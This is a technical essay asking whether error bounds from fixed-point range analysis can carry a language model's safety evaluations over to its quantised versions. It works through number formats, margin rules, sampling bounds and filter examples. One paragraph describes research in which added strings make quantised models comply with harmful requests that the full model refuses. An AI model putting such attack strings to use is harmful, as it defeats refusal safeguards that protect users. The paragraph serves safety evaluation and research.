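# Can fixed-point range analysis carry a model's safety evaluations over to its quantised version?

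## Fixed-point numbers, quantised networks and safety evaluations

Quantisation converts a neural network's numbers into a form that takes fewer bits. Developers commonly train a network in floating-point arithmetic with 16 or 32 bits per number, and many people run a version with 8 or 4. The quantised version computes nearly, but not exactly, the same thing as the original.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of downloadable language models released together in 16-bit and quantised forms. The largest takes 64.0 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and 19.2 gigabytes in a 4-bit version. The report also describes the family's safety evaluations, but doesn't state which form was tested. NVIDIA (2026) then made its own 4-bit version of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, and users downloaded that version 1.7 million times in one month. NVIDIA compared it with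 the 16-bit original on six benchmarks of reasoning, coding and instruction-following, found differences of about one percentage point or less, and listed no safety test. Anyone who deploys NVIDIA's version has Google DeepMind's safety results, but must decide whether they still apply to a model with different weights.

The *parent model* is the floating-point model that developers evaluated, and the *quantised model* is the version with fewer bits. Engineers who program small processors face a similar problem when they design an algorithm in floating point and ship it in fixed point.

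### Floating-point and fixed-point numbers

Fixed-point and floating-point formats both write a real number as a string of digits times a scaling factor. *Customizing number representation and precision* (Sentieys and Menard, 2022) defines a fixed-point number as one whose scaling factor the programmer chooses in advance and which never changes. A floating-point number stores its own scaling factor as an exponent.

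The number 5.375 is 101.011 in binary (4 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/8). In an 8-bit fixed-point format with four integer bits, including the sign bit, and four fractional bits, it becomes 0101.0110. The processor stores only the eight bits, which make the integer 86. The position of the point is a convention, and the programmer recovers the value by dividing by 16 (86/16 = 5.375). Floating point instead shifts the point until a single 1 stands before it, as in scientific notation, giving 1.01011 × 2². The standard 16-bit floating-point format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits after the point.

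With *m* integer bits (sign included) and *n* fractional bits, fixed-point numbers run from −2^(m−1) to 2^(m−1) − 2^(−n) in equal steps of 2^(−n). In the example, they run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625. Floating-point steps grow with the size of the number, so in the 16-bit format neighbouring values are 1/256 apart near 5.375 and 1/2 apart near 1,000. Fixed point has a far narrower range, but the maximum rounding error is the same throughout that range, which makes it convenient to prove a bound on the error.

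A value that falls between two steps has to go to one of them. Truncation drops the surplus digits, which always moves the value down, so 5.42 becomes 5.375. Rounding to nearest gives 5.4375, which is closer. Truncation needs a simpler circuit, but its errors are all in the same direction, so they add up over a long calculation. Rounding to nearest leaves only a small bias, from values exactly halfway between two steps, and designers can remove it by rounding those values to the even neighbour.

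*Overflow*, a different kind of failure, occurs when a result lies outside the range a format can represent. In the same format, adding 3 to 5.375 gives a true sum of 8.375, which exceeds the largest representable number, 7.9375. Without extra circuitry, the result wraps round to the negative end of the range and becomes −7.625, an error of 16. With saturation, the processor returns 7.9375, an error of 0.4375. Sentieys and Menard point out that each fractional bit a designer removes reduces accuracy a little, whereas removing one integer bit too many can ruin the output at once. Fixed-point designers therefore choose the number of integer bits first, using range analysis, which computes bounds on the values each variable can take.

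### Quantising a network

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights (the parameters that training has set), adds the products together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The results, called activations, are the inputs of the next layer. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the usual recipe for moving weights and activations onto a grid of integers. It needs a scale factor *s*, which is the distance between neighbouring grid values, an integer zero-point *z*, which makes real zero land exactly on the grid, and a number of bits *b*. A real value *x* becomes the integer

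q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

where *round* takes the nearest integer and *clamp* replaces anything outside the limits with the nearer limit. This is saturation under another name. To read the value back, the program computes s(q − z).

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) works through an example with a scale factor of 0.1, a zero-point of 10 and 8 bits, giving integers from 0 to 255. The value 3.7 becomes 47 and comes back as 3.7. The value 3.75 becomes 48 and comes back as 3.8, a *rounding error* of 0.05. The value 30 would become 310, but clamp limits it to 255 and it comes back as 24.5, a *clipping error* of 5.5. Rounding error is at most half the scale factor, while clipping error grows without limit as a value moves further outside the range.

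Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A scale factor of 0.125 would extend the grid far enough to hold 30, but would raise the worst rounding error for every other value from 0.05 to 0.0625. This scale is also a power of two, 2⁻³. When the scale is a power of two and the zero-point is 0, the quantised value is a fixed-point number in the strict sense, and the processor can rescale it by shifting bits. With any other scale, the value is still an integer on an evenly spaced grid, and much of the fixed-point designer's reasoning still applies.

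If all of a layer's weights share one scale factor and all of its inputs share another, both factors can be moved outside the sum, so the processor can multiply and add using only integers. It keeps the running total in a wider register, typically of 32 bits, because a long sum of 8-bit products would overflow a narrow one. It then rounds the total back to 8 bits for the next layer.

Small rounding errors can change a model's answer. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a toy classifier and a 4-bit version that rounds values to multiples of 1/15. One neuron in the parent multiplies the input 0.7 by a weight of 0.9 and subtracts 0.63, which leaves exactly 0, and the class that depends on this neuron loses to a rival whose score is 0.01. In the 4-bit version, 0.7 becomes 11/15 and 0.9 becomes 14/15. Their product is about 0.684, and subtracting 0.63 leaves 0.054, which is rounded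 up to 1/15, so the class wins. This is a *flip*, an input on which the quantised model's answer differs from the parent's. With an input of 0.8, the two versions agree.

Developers can quantise a model after training or during it. Post-training quantisation converts a finished network with little or no data. In quantisation-aware training, which Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the network learns to compensate for it. The training program keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, because rounding would otherwise erase the small updates from which the network learns. In *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), Google started the quantised version of its model from the finished floating-point version and trained it to imitate that version.

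This choice matters for any comparison between the two versions. Plain rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, unless the weight is clipped, while further training can move it by any amount. Some post-training methods can too. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPTQ, one of the most popular of these methods, quantises a table of weights column by column and adjusts later columns to compensate for the error made in earlier ones. A quantised weight can therefore be more than half a step from the original, but anyone who has both sets of weights can measure the difference.

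Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 when both have 4 bits. Google's developer documentation offers the W4A16 combination for Gemma 4. Activations are harder to handle than weights because they depend on the input, whereas weights are fixed when the model ships, so their errors are known constants. A developer either estimates the activations' range from sample inputs, a step called calibration, or has the program measure it for each input. NVIDIA calibrated its 4-bit Gemma on news articles and a collection of conversations. Song and colleagues describe how, in language models, a few tokens (the words and word fragments that the model processes) produce activations so large that they dominate the range, which crowds nearly all the other values onto a few grid steps. A guarantee about quantised activations has to hold for untested inputs, including those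 that produce larger outliers than the calibration data did.

### Reasons for quantising, and the formats of 2026

Nagel and colleagues estimate that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for a network's numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for its matrix multiplications by a factor of 16. Memory often determines whether a machine can run a large model at all. OpenAI reports in its gpt-oss model card that storing most of the weights at 4.25 bits each lets a model of 117 billion parameters fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Using fewer bits also increases speed. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4 (2025)* reports that 4-bit arithmetic has two to three times the throughput of 8-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

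The case for integers has been that they use less energy. Sentieys and Menard laid out integer and floating-point circuits in the same chip technology and found that adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 27 times the energy of adding two 32-bit integers. They also found that the gap narrows as the numbers get shorter, so very short floating-point formats are more attractive than the 32-bit figure suggests.

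In 2026 developers use both kinds. Integers remain common on phones and personal computers. Google DeepMind's mobile versions of Gemma 4 combine 2-bit and 4-bit integer weights with 8-bit integer activations, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* with 4-bit integer weights needs 191 megabytes to process text on a Pixel 11 Pro. For data-centre chips the newer choice is a block format, in which a group of very short numbers shares one scale. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) standardised several block formats on behalf of a group of chip and software companies, and NVIDIA has added its own variant, NVFP4.

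| Format | Each element | Elements per scale | Shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXINT8 | 8-bit fixed-point number, steps of 1/64 | 32 | power of two |
| MXFP6 | 6-bit floating-point number, up to ±7.5 or ±28 depending on the variant | 32 | power of two |
| MXFP4 | 4-bit floating-point number, up to ±6 | 32 | power of two |
| NVFP4 | 4-bit floating-point number, up to ±6 | 16 | 8-bit floating-point number, plus one further scale for the whole tensor (array of numbers) |

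MXFP4 and NVFP4 are floating-point formats, though their 4-bit width makes them easy to mistake for fixed-point ones. An element can take only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the gap between neighbours widens from 0.5 near zero to 2 at the top. The scale also varies between blocks and, for activations, between inputs. MXINT8 is the only format in the table with fixed-point elements, which have a sign bit, one integer bit and six fractional bits, but its shared scale still varies.

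A scale chosen from the data doesn't rule out clipping either. Suppose the largest value in an MXFP4 block is 7. The standard's basic rule divides the largest power of two that does not exceed 7, which is 4, by the largest power of two an element can hold, also 4. The scale is therefore 1, and the 7 is clipped to 6. Frumkin and colleagues propose rounding the scale up to 2 when the largest value reaches 7. The 7 then falls halfway between two grid values and becomes 6 or 8, while the other values in the block are rounded to a coarser grid.

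The term "4-bit model" is also imprecise, because developers usually leave the non-linear layers and the table that turns tokens into numbers at 16 bits, since these are sensitive to rounding. The starting point isn't always a floating-point model either. NVIDIA produced *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* from a model whose weights were already 4-bit integers, by expanding them to 16-bit floating point and then quantising them again onto the NVFP4 grid. For such a model, evaluators have to specify which earlier version counts as the original before asking whether its safety evaluations carry over.

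### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation is a test or proof that a system avoids a specified harm under specified conditions. Its result may be a pass or fail on one property, or a rate over many trials.

When a controller fails, the harm is usually physical. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and researchers have trained neural networks to do its job by choosing a manoeuvre based on the relative position and motion of another aircraft. An evaluator can try to prove that the network never chooses a forbidden manoeuvre in any encounter within stated limits, or can simulate many encounters and check that the aircraft stay apart. Quantisation can invalidate either result. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found that an 8-bit version of an ACAS Xu network can steer an aircraft more than 13 miles away from the path its parent would have taken. That deviation is not itself a collision,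 but simulations of the parent do not show whether the aircraft would stay apart on the new path.

A typical safety evaluation of a language model measures its refusal rate. Evaluators give the model a list of harmful requests, and people or a grading program label each reply as a refusal or as help. A model that refuses 990 of 1,000 requests has a refusal rate of 99%. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both this kind of measure and the refusal rate on benign requests, which guards against mistaking a model that refuses everything for a safe one. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 against policies covering areas such as child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions and hate speech, with all external safety filters switched off so that the results would reflect the model itself.

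A bound on how far quantisation can move a network's outputs is much closer to a safety result for a collision-avoidance controller than for a chatbot. In the controller, the largest or smallest of a handful of outputs determines the decision. A chatbot's network instead scores every token that could come next, and a program picks one. This repeats until the reply is complete, and a grader then judges the whole text.

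Embedded engineers use worst-case range analysis to prove that kind of bound on how far a fixed-point program can stray from its floating-point reference, for any input within declared limits. Can the same method certify that a neural network's safety results still hold after quantisation, without rerunning the evaluations?

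## What has to hold for an evaluation result to carry over

In aircraft certification, developers normally have to verify software on the computer that will run it in flight, unless they can justify using results from a different one. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) worked out such a justification for neural networks on helicopters in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. They test the trained network against a stricter error limit than the one permitted, then check that the version on the aircraft's computer stays close enough to the trained one for the difference to fit within the remaining margin.

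The same reasoning applies to a quantised model, and it depends on four conditions:

1. **Error bound.** Engineers have proved that no output of the quantised model differs from the parent's by more than a number ε, for any input in a declared input box (a stated interval for each input).
2. **Coverage.** The box contains every input that the shipped model will meet.
3. **Margin.** The parent's result has enough room that a change of ε in the outputs cannot reverse it.
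4. **Same arithmetic.** The calculation that the engineers analysed is the one that runs on the device.

If all four hold, the quantised model inherits the result and nobody needs to rerun the evaluation.

### The error bound and its box

The comparison involves three functions. Let F be the network as a mathematician would write it, with the parent's weights and exact real numbers. Let P be the floating-point parent, which rounds as it calculates, and let Q be the quantised model. Exact arithmetic is easier to reason about, so Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, and Cooke, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, treat the parent as F and bound its distance from Q. The evaluation results, however, belong to P. The triangle inequality connects the three:

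|P(x) − Q(x)| ≤ |P(x) − F(x)| + |F(x) − Q(x)|

A certificate therefore has to add the parent's own rounding error to the error from quantisation.

The parent's share isn't always negligible. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several number formats on 500 questions. For each question, they recorded the network's score for every possible first token of the answer and noted the largest change in any score from a 32-bit run. This change averaged 0.257 for BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with fewer digits than the standard one, and 0.974 for a version with weights rounded to 8-bit floating point. Suppose the BF16 version is the parent and the 32-bit run stands in for F. The distance between the BF16 and 8-bit versions averaged 0.991. This is within the 1.231 that the triangle inequality allows but more than 0.974,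 so an engineer who treated the parent as exact would have understated the error.

An analysis is *sound* if it never certifies a false bound, and *complete* if it can also confirm every true one. A certificate needs soundness. A sound but incomplete analysis is safe to rely on, but it will sometimes fail to certify a good model. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, quantised to 4 bits. When each input can take seven values, their quick method proves that the output error lies between −0.245 and 0.118. Running the original and quantised networks on all 49 input combinations shows that the error never exceeds 0.152 in size. If an engineer needed an error below 0.2, the quick method would return "Unknown", even though the network meets the requirement. Their tool, QEBVerif, then runs a slower, complete method, which encodes both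 networks as a system of equations and inequalities and searches for an input that breaks the bound.

Checking every input is sound and complete, and *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) recommends it for networks with few inputs. The check can run on the target implementation, so engineers don't have to model its arithmetic. But each added 8-bit input multiplies the number of cases by 256, so two inputs have 65,536 combinations and five have about 1.1 trillion. If engineers can check every input, they can also test the safety property directly on the quantised model and don't need the parent's results.

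An error bound guarantees nothing for inputs outside its box. Developers usually rescale inputs to an interval such as 0 to 1, so Cooke and colleagues argue that assuming bounded inputs is reasonable. But rescaled inputs can still fall outside the interval. If a developer maps temperatures between 0 and 100 degrees onto 0 to 1, a reading of 150 becomes 1.5 unless the program clips it. The box can also be small. QEBVerif works on the neighbourhood of a single input, so a proof for one image covers only images in which every pixel is within a stated distance of the corresponding pixel in the original.

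The condition on arithmetic covers the order of operations as well as the formulas and number formats. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which engineers can specify a network: the mathematical formulas, the number formats (including what happens on overflow), the order of the individual additions and multiplications, and the hardware units that carry them out. Two programs with the same formulas and formats can still give different results if they add in a different order, so a bound proved for one order may not hold for the other.

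### How much margin a decision needs

Suppose a network chooses the option with the highest score, *a*, and the next-highest score is *b*. If quantisation changes each score by at most ε, the chosen option still scores at least *a* − ε, and every other option scores at most *b* + ε. The choice therefore stays the same whenever the original lead, *a* − *b*, is greater than 2ε.

For example, suppose a collision-avoidance network gives "climb" a score of 4.1 and "turn left" a score of 3.6, a lead of 0.5. If quantisation changes each score by at most ε = 0.2, the worst case is 3.9 against 3.8, and the network still chooses to climb. With ε = 0.3, the worst case is 3.8 against 3.9, so the certificate can't rule out a different choice. The choice may still stay the same, because the two scores may not move in opposite directions by the full amount.

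The rule needs a bound on every score. For classification, Zhang and colleagues bound only the score of the class that the parent predicts. This is a legitimate measure of quantisation error, but it doesn't guarantee that the quantised model predicts the same class, because another class whose score has no bound could score higher.

Whether ε is small enough also depends on the margin. Cooke and colleagues took a network with one input, one output and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and truncated its weights and biases to four decimal places. They proved an error bound of 0.5008, which they describe as very small compared with the range of the outputs. If a network has a single output that must not exceed a limit, the margin has to be larger than ε rather than 2ε, because only one number changes. Under this bound, an output that stays 0.6 below its limit before truncation will remain within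 it afterwards, but one that stays only 0.4 below might exceed it.

Wu and Xu proved the 2ε rule for a language model that always picks the highest-scoring token, and their measurements show how conservative it can be. With 8-bit weights, the largest score change on any of the 500 questions was 2.342. A single bound covering all the questions would have to be at least that large, so it would protect only choices with a lead above 4.68. The median lead was 2.31, so more than half of the questions would get no guarantee. The first token changed on only 22 questions (4.4%), all with a lead below 1, so the certificate would have been correct but left most of the stable answers unproved.

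### When the model draws its answer at random

Chatbots usually pick each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. If token *v* has score *z*ᵥ, its probability is

p(v) = exp(*z*ᵥ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵤ/τ)

where the sum runs over all tokens *u*. The *temperature* τ is a setting that controls the randomness: a low value concentrates the probability on the top scores. A large lead no longer settles the matter, because even unlikely tokens come up occasionally. The certificate has to limit how much more likely a bad answer can become.

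Suppose again that quantisation moves every score by at most ε. The top of the fraction can grow by a factor of at most exp(ε/τ), and the bottom can shrink by at most the same factor. The probability of any one token therefore grows by at most exp(2ε/τ). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for an answer of T tokens the limit is

exp(2εT/τ)

The same limit applies to the probability of any set of T-token answers, such as all those that give harmful help, because adding up the answers in a set doesn't change the factor. Each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so the bound ε has to hold for the user's prompt followed by every partial answer the model could reach. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) use the same mathematics in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* to limit what a paraphrase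 can reveal about a private document. They force all scores into a fixed range, so swapping one document for another changes each score by at most the width of that range. That width takes the place of ε in their formula.

The exponent grows with the length of the answer, so long answers require a very small ε. For 500 tokens at temperature 1, ε = 0.001 gives a factor of about 2.7. If the parent gives harmful help in 1% of its answers, the quantised model does so in at most 2.7%. With ε = 0.01 the factor is about 22,000, so the rule sets no limit on any behaviour that the parent shows in more than 1 in 22,000 answers. The factor stays below 2 only if ε is under 0.0007. In Wu and Xu's measurements, going from 32-bit to standard 16-bit floating point moved the most-affected score by 0.033 on average, nearly 50 times that limit.

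The probabilities usually move far less than this worst case. Wu and Xu measured the change in the whole distribution over the first token and found that it averaged about 7% of what their bound permits. But they measured this on short questions they had chosen, and a certificate is meant to cover questions nobody has tried.

A common setting removes even this limit. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), *top-p sampling* is the default in the conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The program keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and gives every other token a probability of zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". With *p* = 0.95, "is" is the only token allowed.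 If quantisation lowers the score of "is" by 0.12 and raises all the others by 0.12, the probability of "is" at temperature 1 falls just below 0.95, and the next most likely token enters the set. That token's probability was zero in the parent and is positive in the quantised model, so no finite factor limits the increase.

*Top-k sampling*, which keeps the *k* highest-scoring tokens, has the same problem, since a small change in scores can swap the last token inside the set for one outside it. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025) dealt with this in *InvisibleInk*, for a system that writes text based on private documents. They choose the allowed tokens from scores that don't depend on those documents, and lower the cut-off by twice the largest possible shift to keep every token that belongs in the top *k*. The allowed set is then the same whichever documents the system uses, and the ratio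 is finite again. A phone that holds only the quantised model doesn't have the parent's scores, so it can't use them to build a shared set.

Evaluators could test the parent without truncation instead. Top-p sampling raises the probability of an allowed token by a factor of at most 1/*p*, which puts a finite limit on how much more likely an answer can be from the quantised model than from the parent. But the factor multiplies with every token, so for *p* = 0.95 and a 500-token answer the limit is about 140 billion, before adding any effect of quantisation.

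### What different evaluations need

A proof about the parent carries over most easily, provided that it leaves a margin. Suppose engineers have proved that a controller's output never exceeds 4.7 anywhere in the box, and the safety limit is 5.0. Any ε up to 0.3 preserves the result. If they have proved only that the output stays below 5.0, they don't know the margin, and even a tiny error could push the output over the limit. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) gives a small example of a network that satisfies its property in exact arithmetic but violates it in fixed point with four integer and six fractional bits.

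A certificate is worthwhile only for inputs that nobody has tested, because the developer can rerun a fixed list of tests on the quantised model. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) takes this retesting approach. It allows the weights to be quantised when a network is converted for its target hardware, because the engineers compute the final certification figures on the converted network. Rerunning the tests also catches errors in the conversion software that a proof might have excluded by assumption.

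On those inputs the quantised model has the parent's faults as well as its good behaviour. If the parent ranks a dangerous manoeuvre first by a margin of 1, an ε of 0.2 guarantees that the quantised network ranks it first too. An error bound shows only that the two models behave alike, so evidence that the behaviour is safe has to come from the parent's evaluation.

Many evaluations estimate a rate or an average from a sample. For a classifier, the margin rule means that accuracy on the sample can fall by no more than the share of items whose lead is 2ε or less. If 30 of 1,000 items have leads that small, accuracy falls by at most three percentage points. Engineers can count those items using the parent alone. This loss is in addition to the usual statistical uncertainty about how well the sample represents real use.

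Valot and colleagues used 4,288 samples to test a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, so quantisation could add up to 0.44 without breaking that limit. The requirement on R² was much tighter. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the predictions explain across all the samples. The network's R² was 0.841 and had to be at least 0.83, which they calculated left room for a change of only 0.008 in any prediction. The 14-bit integer version differed from the original by at most 0.002 and passed. The 12-bit version differed by up to 0.02 and failed, though it was far inside the limit for the largest error.

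Valot and colleagues' calculation for R² is too generous for a worst-case guarantee. If a prediction is off by *d* and quantisation adds *e*, the squared error grows by 2*de* + *e*². They use the average of *d*, which is only 0.017 in size because positive and negative errors cancel. But quantisation could push each prediction further in the direction in which it was already wrong, so a worst-case calculation has to use the average size of *d*, 0.053. The permitted change then drops to about 0.003, and the 14-bit version still stays within it. They also measured the differences between versions only on the test samples, and leave a sound proof of a bound to future research.

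A failed search for bad behaviour is harder to carry over. Evaluators may spend weeks trying to make a model give dangerous instructions and report that they found no way to do it. This result has no margin, because it doesn't show how close the model came on the prompts they tried, or what it would do on others. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found strings that are harmless when added to a request to the full model but make quantised versions comply with requests they should refuse. Someone who tried such a string on only the full model would have recorded a failed attack. Even if evaluators kept the scores from every attempt, the margin rule would cover only those attempts, and an attacker who has downloaded the quantised model can search it directly.

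Some capability tests involve *fine-tuning*, in which evaluators train the model further on a dangerous task to find out what a determined user could get it to do. An error bound compares two fixed sets of weights, so it no longer applies after the first step of fine-tuning changes them. Small initial differences between the two models can also make them diverge as training continues. To carry this kind of result over, engineers would need a bound that covers the whole training process for every dataset a user might choose.

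## A digital filter: how fixed-point designers choose word lengths

A digital filter turns one stream of numbers into another, for example to smooth the readings from a sensor. This small one is enough to show how engineers prove an error bound for a fixed-point program:

y[n] = 0.9y[n−1] + x[n]

Here x[n] is the latest reading and y[n] is the latest output. Each output is the new reading plus 90% of the previous output, so an old reading's influence fades gradually. Suppose y starts at 0, every reading lies between −1 and 1 (the declared input box), and the fixed-point output must stay within 0.01 of the exact output.

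*Analysis of Finite Word-Length Effects in Fixed-Point Systems* (Ménard, Caffarena and colleagues, 2019) describes the designer's task as an optimisation problem of finding the word lengths that use the fewest resources while keeping the loss of precision below a stated limit. The designer chooses the number of integer bits first, then uses the error limit to determine the number of fractional bits.

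### Integer bits: range analysis

*Interval arithmetic* is the simplest way to bound a variable. It replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it, and calculates new intervals from the end points:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd

At the start, y is 0. After one reading it lies in [−1, 1], after two in [−1.9, 1.9] and after three in [−2.71, 2.71]. The interval keeps growing, but by less each time, and it never goes beyond [−10, 10]. To prove this for any number of readings, suppose y[n−1] is in [−10, 10]. Then 0.9y[n−1] is in [−9, 9], and adding a reading from [−1, 1] gives [−10, 10] again. Since y starts inside this interval, it can't leave. No smaller interval would contain every possible y, because a constant reading of 1 brings y arbitrarily close to 10, and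 a constant reading of −1 brings it arbitrarily close to −10.

The designer gives y four integer bits and a sign bit, which cover −16 to just under 16, because three integer bits would reach only 8.

### Fractional bits: precision analysis

Multiplying y by 0.9 produces more digits than the format can hold, so the processor has to round at every step. If it keeps the full product, adds the reading (which already fits the format) and rounds the sum to the nearest value, each rounding is off by at most half a step, which is 2^−(f+1) with f fractional bits.

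Feedback makes these errors build up. An error in one output passes into the next, multiplied by 0.9, and the new rounding error r[n] adds to it:

e[n] = 0.9e[n−1] + r[n]

This is the original filter with rounding errors in place of readings, so by the same argument the total error can't exceed ten times the largest single rounding error. Eight fractional bits give a bound of 0.0195, which exceeds the error budget, and nine give 0.0098, which is just within it.

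Designers of less critical systems often treat rounding errors as random noise instead. For nine fractional bits, this gives a standard deviation of only 0.0013. But in a feedback loop the errors can all have the same sign. Suppose the readings drop to 0 and y decays until it is five steps above zero, at 5/512. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 4.5 steps, which the processor rounds back up to 5. The fixed-point output stays at 0.0098 while the exact output continues towards 0, so the error reaches the worst-case bound. This is a simple case of a *limit cycle*, in which rounding sustains a nonzero output after the input has stopped.

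The calculation so far assumes that the processor multiplies by exactly 0.9, but 0.9 has no exact binary form. With nine fractional bits, the nearest value is 461/512, or about 0.90039. Because y can be as large as 10, the difference of 0.00039 can add 0.0039 to the error at every step, and feedback multiplies that by ten. The total is about 0.039, nearly four times the error budget. A constant reading of 1, for example, drives the output towards 10.039 instead of 10.

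Ménard and colleagues warn that coefficient errors can even make a stable filter unstable. If the coefficient were 0.999, storing it with eight fractional bits would round it to exactly 1. The filter would then add up all its readings without discounting the older ones, and its output could grow without limit. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the coefficient and the activations to y, so a bound that covers only the rounding of activations leaves out the error from rounding the weights.

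### Word-length optimisation

The designer can fix the example by storing y, 0.9, or both with more fractional bits. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the product of the two word lengths is a rough guide to the multiplier's size.

| Fractional bits in y | Fractional bits in 0.9 | Rounding error | Coefficient error | Total bound | Multiplier size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
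| 9 | 9 | 0.0098 | 0.0392 | 0.0490 | 14 × 9 = 126 |
| 9 | 17 | 0.0098 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 | 14 × 17 = 238 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.0049 | 0.0024 | 0.0073 | 15 × 13 = 195 |
| 13 | 13 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.0031 | 18 × 13 = 234 |
| 15 | 11 | 0.0002 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 | 20 × 11 = 220 |

If y has nine fractional bits, the coefficient needs 17, because rounding y already uses up almost all of the allowed error. With ten bits for y, the coefficient needs only 13. If the designer used the same number of fractional bits for both, each would need 13, and the multiplier would be 20% larger than with 10 for y and 13 for the coefficient.

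The output of the version with 10 and 13 bits is now certified to stay within 0.0073 of the exact filter's for every sequence of readings in the box, however long. No finite set of tests could establish this bound. If an alarm sounds whenever the output exceeds 9, the alarm can differ between the two versions only when the exact output is within 0.0073 of 9.

Real designs have many more variables. Hilaire, Ouzia and Lopez (2019), in *Optimal Word-Length Allocation for the Fixed-Point Implementation of Linear Filters and Controllers*, carried out all three steps with worst-case bounds, for readings of up to 10 and a permitted error of 1/64. One example was a controller that damps unpleasant oscillations in a car by adjusting the engine's torque. With one word length for all 11 variables, it needed 16 bits for each, or 176 in total. When each variable could have its own word length, the best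 allocation totalled 149 bits, 15% fewer, and gave one variable only three bits.

For a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, they reduced the total from 324 bits to 284. All of the saving came from the output, which went from 54 bits to 14. The five internal variables still needed 270 bits in total, because they can grow to trillions while the output stays below 32. The results table also lists a much larger saving for a third example, from 341 bits to 78. But that design would store its outputs in steps of 4,096 or more, so it can't meet an error limit of 1/64.

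Hilaire and colleagues counted bits and didn't measure finished circuits. They found that problems with more than about 50 variables and ten error limits were very hard to solve. The task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Ménard and colleagues add that removing bits at one point inside a system can occasionally reduce the error at its output, so a search can't assume that more bits are always better. Practical tools look for a good solution, which may not be the best one. The 2005 tool MiniBit proves its bounds with a refinement of interval arithmetic. It chooses word lengths by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and becomes steadily less likely to accept ones that make the solution worse. MiniBit handles only systems without feedback.

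### Where interval arithmetic fails

Interval arithmetic doesn't track whether its inputs depend on each other. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [−2, 2], as if the two copies of x could take different values. Engineers call this the *dependency problem*. It didn't affect the first filter, where each step combines the previous output with a reading that doesn't depend on it.

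A filter that uses its last two outputs is different:

y[n] = 1.6y[n−1] − 0.8y[n−2] + x[n]

This filter is stable. After a single reading of 1 followed by zeros, its output oscillates and dies away. y[n−1] and y[n−2] depend on the same earlier readings, and when one is large and positive the other usually is too, so the subtraction cancels much of their effect. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence, so it has to allow for y[n−1] at its maximum and y[n−2] at its minimum together. If the last two intervals reach ±r₁ and ±r₂, the next reaches ±(1.6r₁ + 0.8r₂ + 1). Starting from rest, the bounds are 1, 2.6, 5.96, 12.6 and 26, and they keep roughly doubling, reaching about 1.7 million after 21 readings.

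The result is sound, since the output lies within those limits, but designers can't use it. Ménard and colleagues report that interval arithmetic gives no useful result for most filters with feedback whose response oscillates in this way. Splitting the intervals into smaller ones doesn't solve the problem.

*Affine arithmetic* keeps the missing information. It writes each quantity as a central value plus a sum of named unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If x is the unknown ε₁, then x − x is ε₁ − ε₁, which is 0. In the second filter, each reading is a new unknown, and the first three outputs are

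- y[0] = ε₀
- y[1] = 1.6ε₀ + ε₁
- y[2] = 1.6(1.6ε₀ + ε₁) − 0.8ε₀ + ε₂ = 1.76ε₀ + 1.6ε₁ + ε₂

The largest possible y[2] is the sum of the absolute values of these coefficients, 4.36. This is lower than the 5.96 from interval arithmetic because the two contributions from ε₀ partly cancel, as they do in the filter itself.

These coefficients (1, 1.6, 1.76 and so on) are the *impulse response*, the outputs that follow a single reading of 1 when all other readings are 0. Every output of a linear filter is a sum of past readings weighted by the impulse response. If no reading exceeds M in size, no output can exceed

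M × (|h₀| + |h₁| + |h₂| + …)

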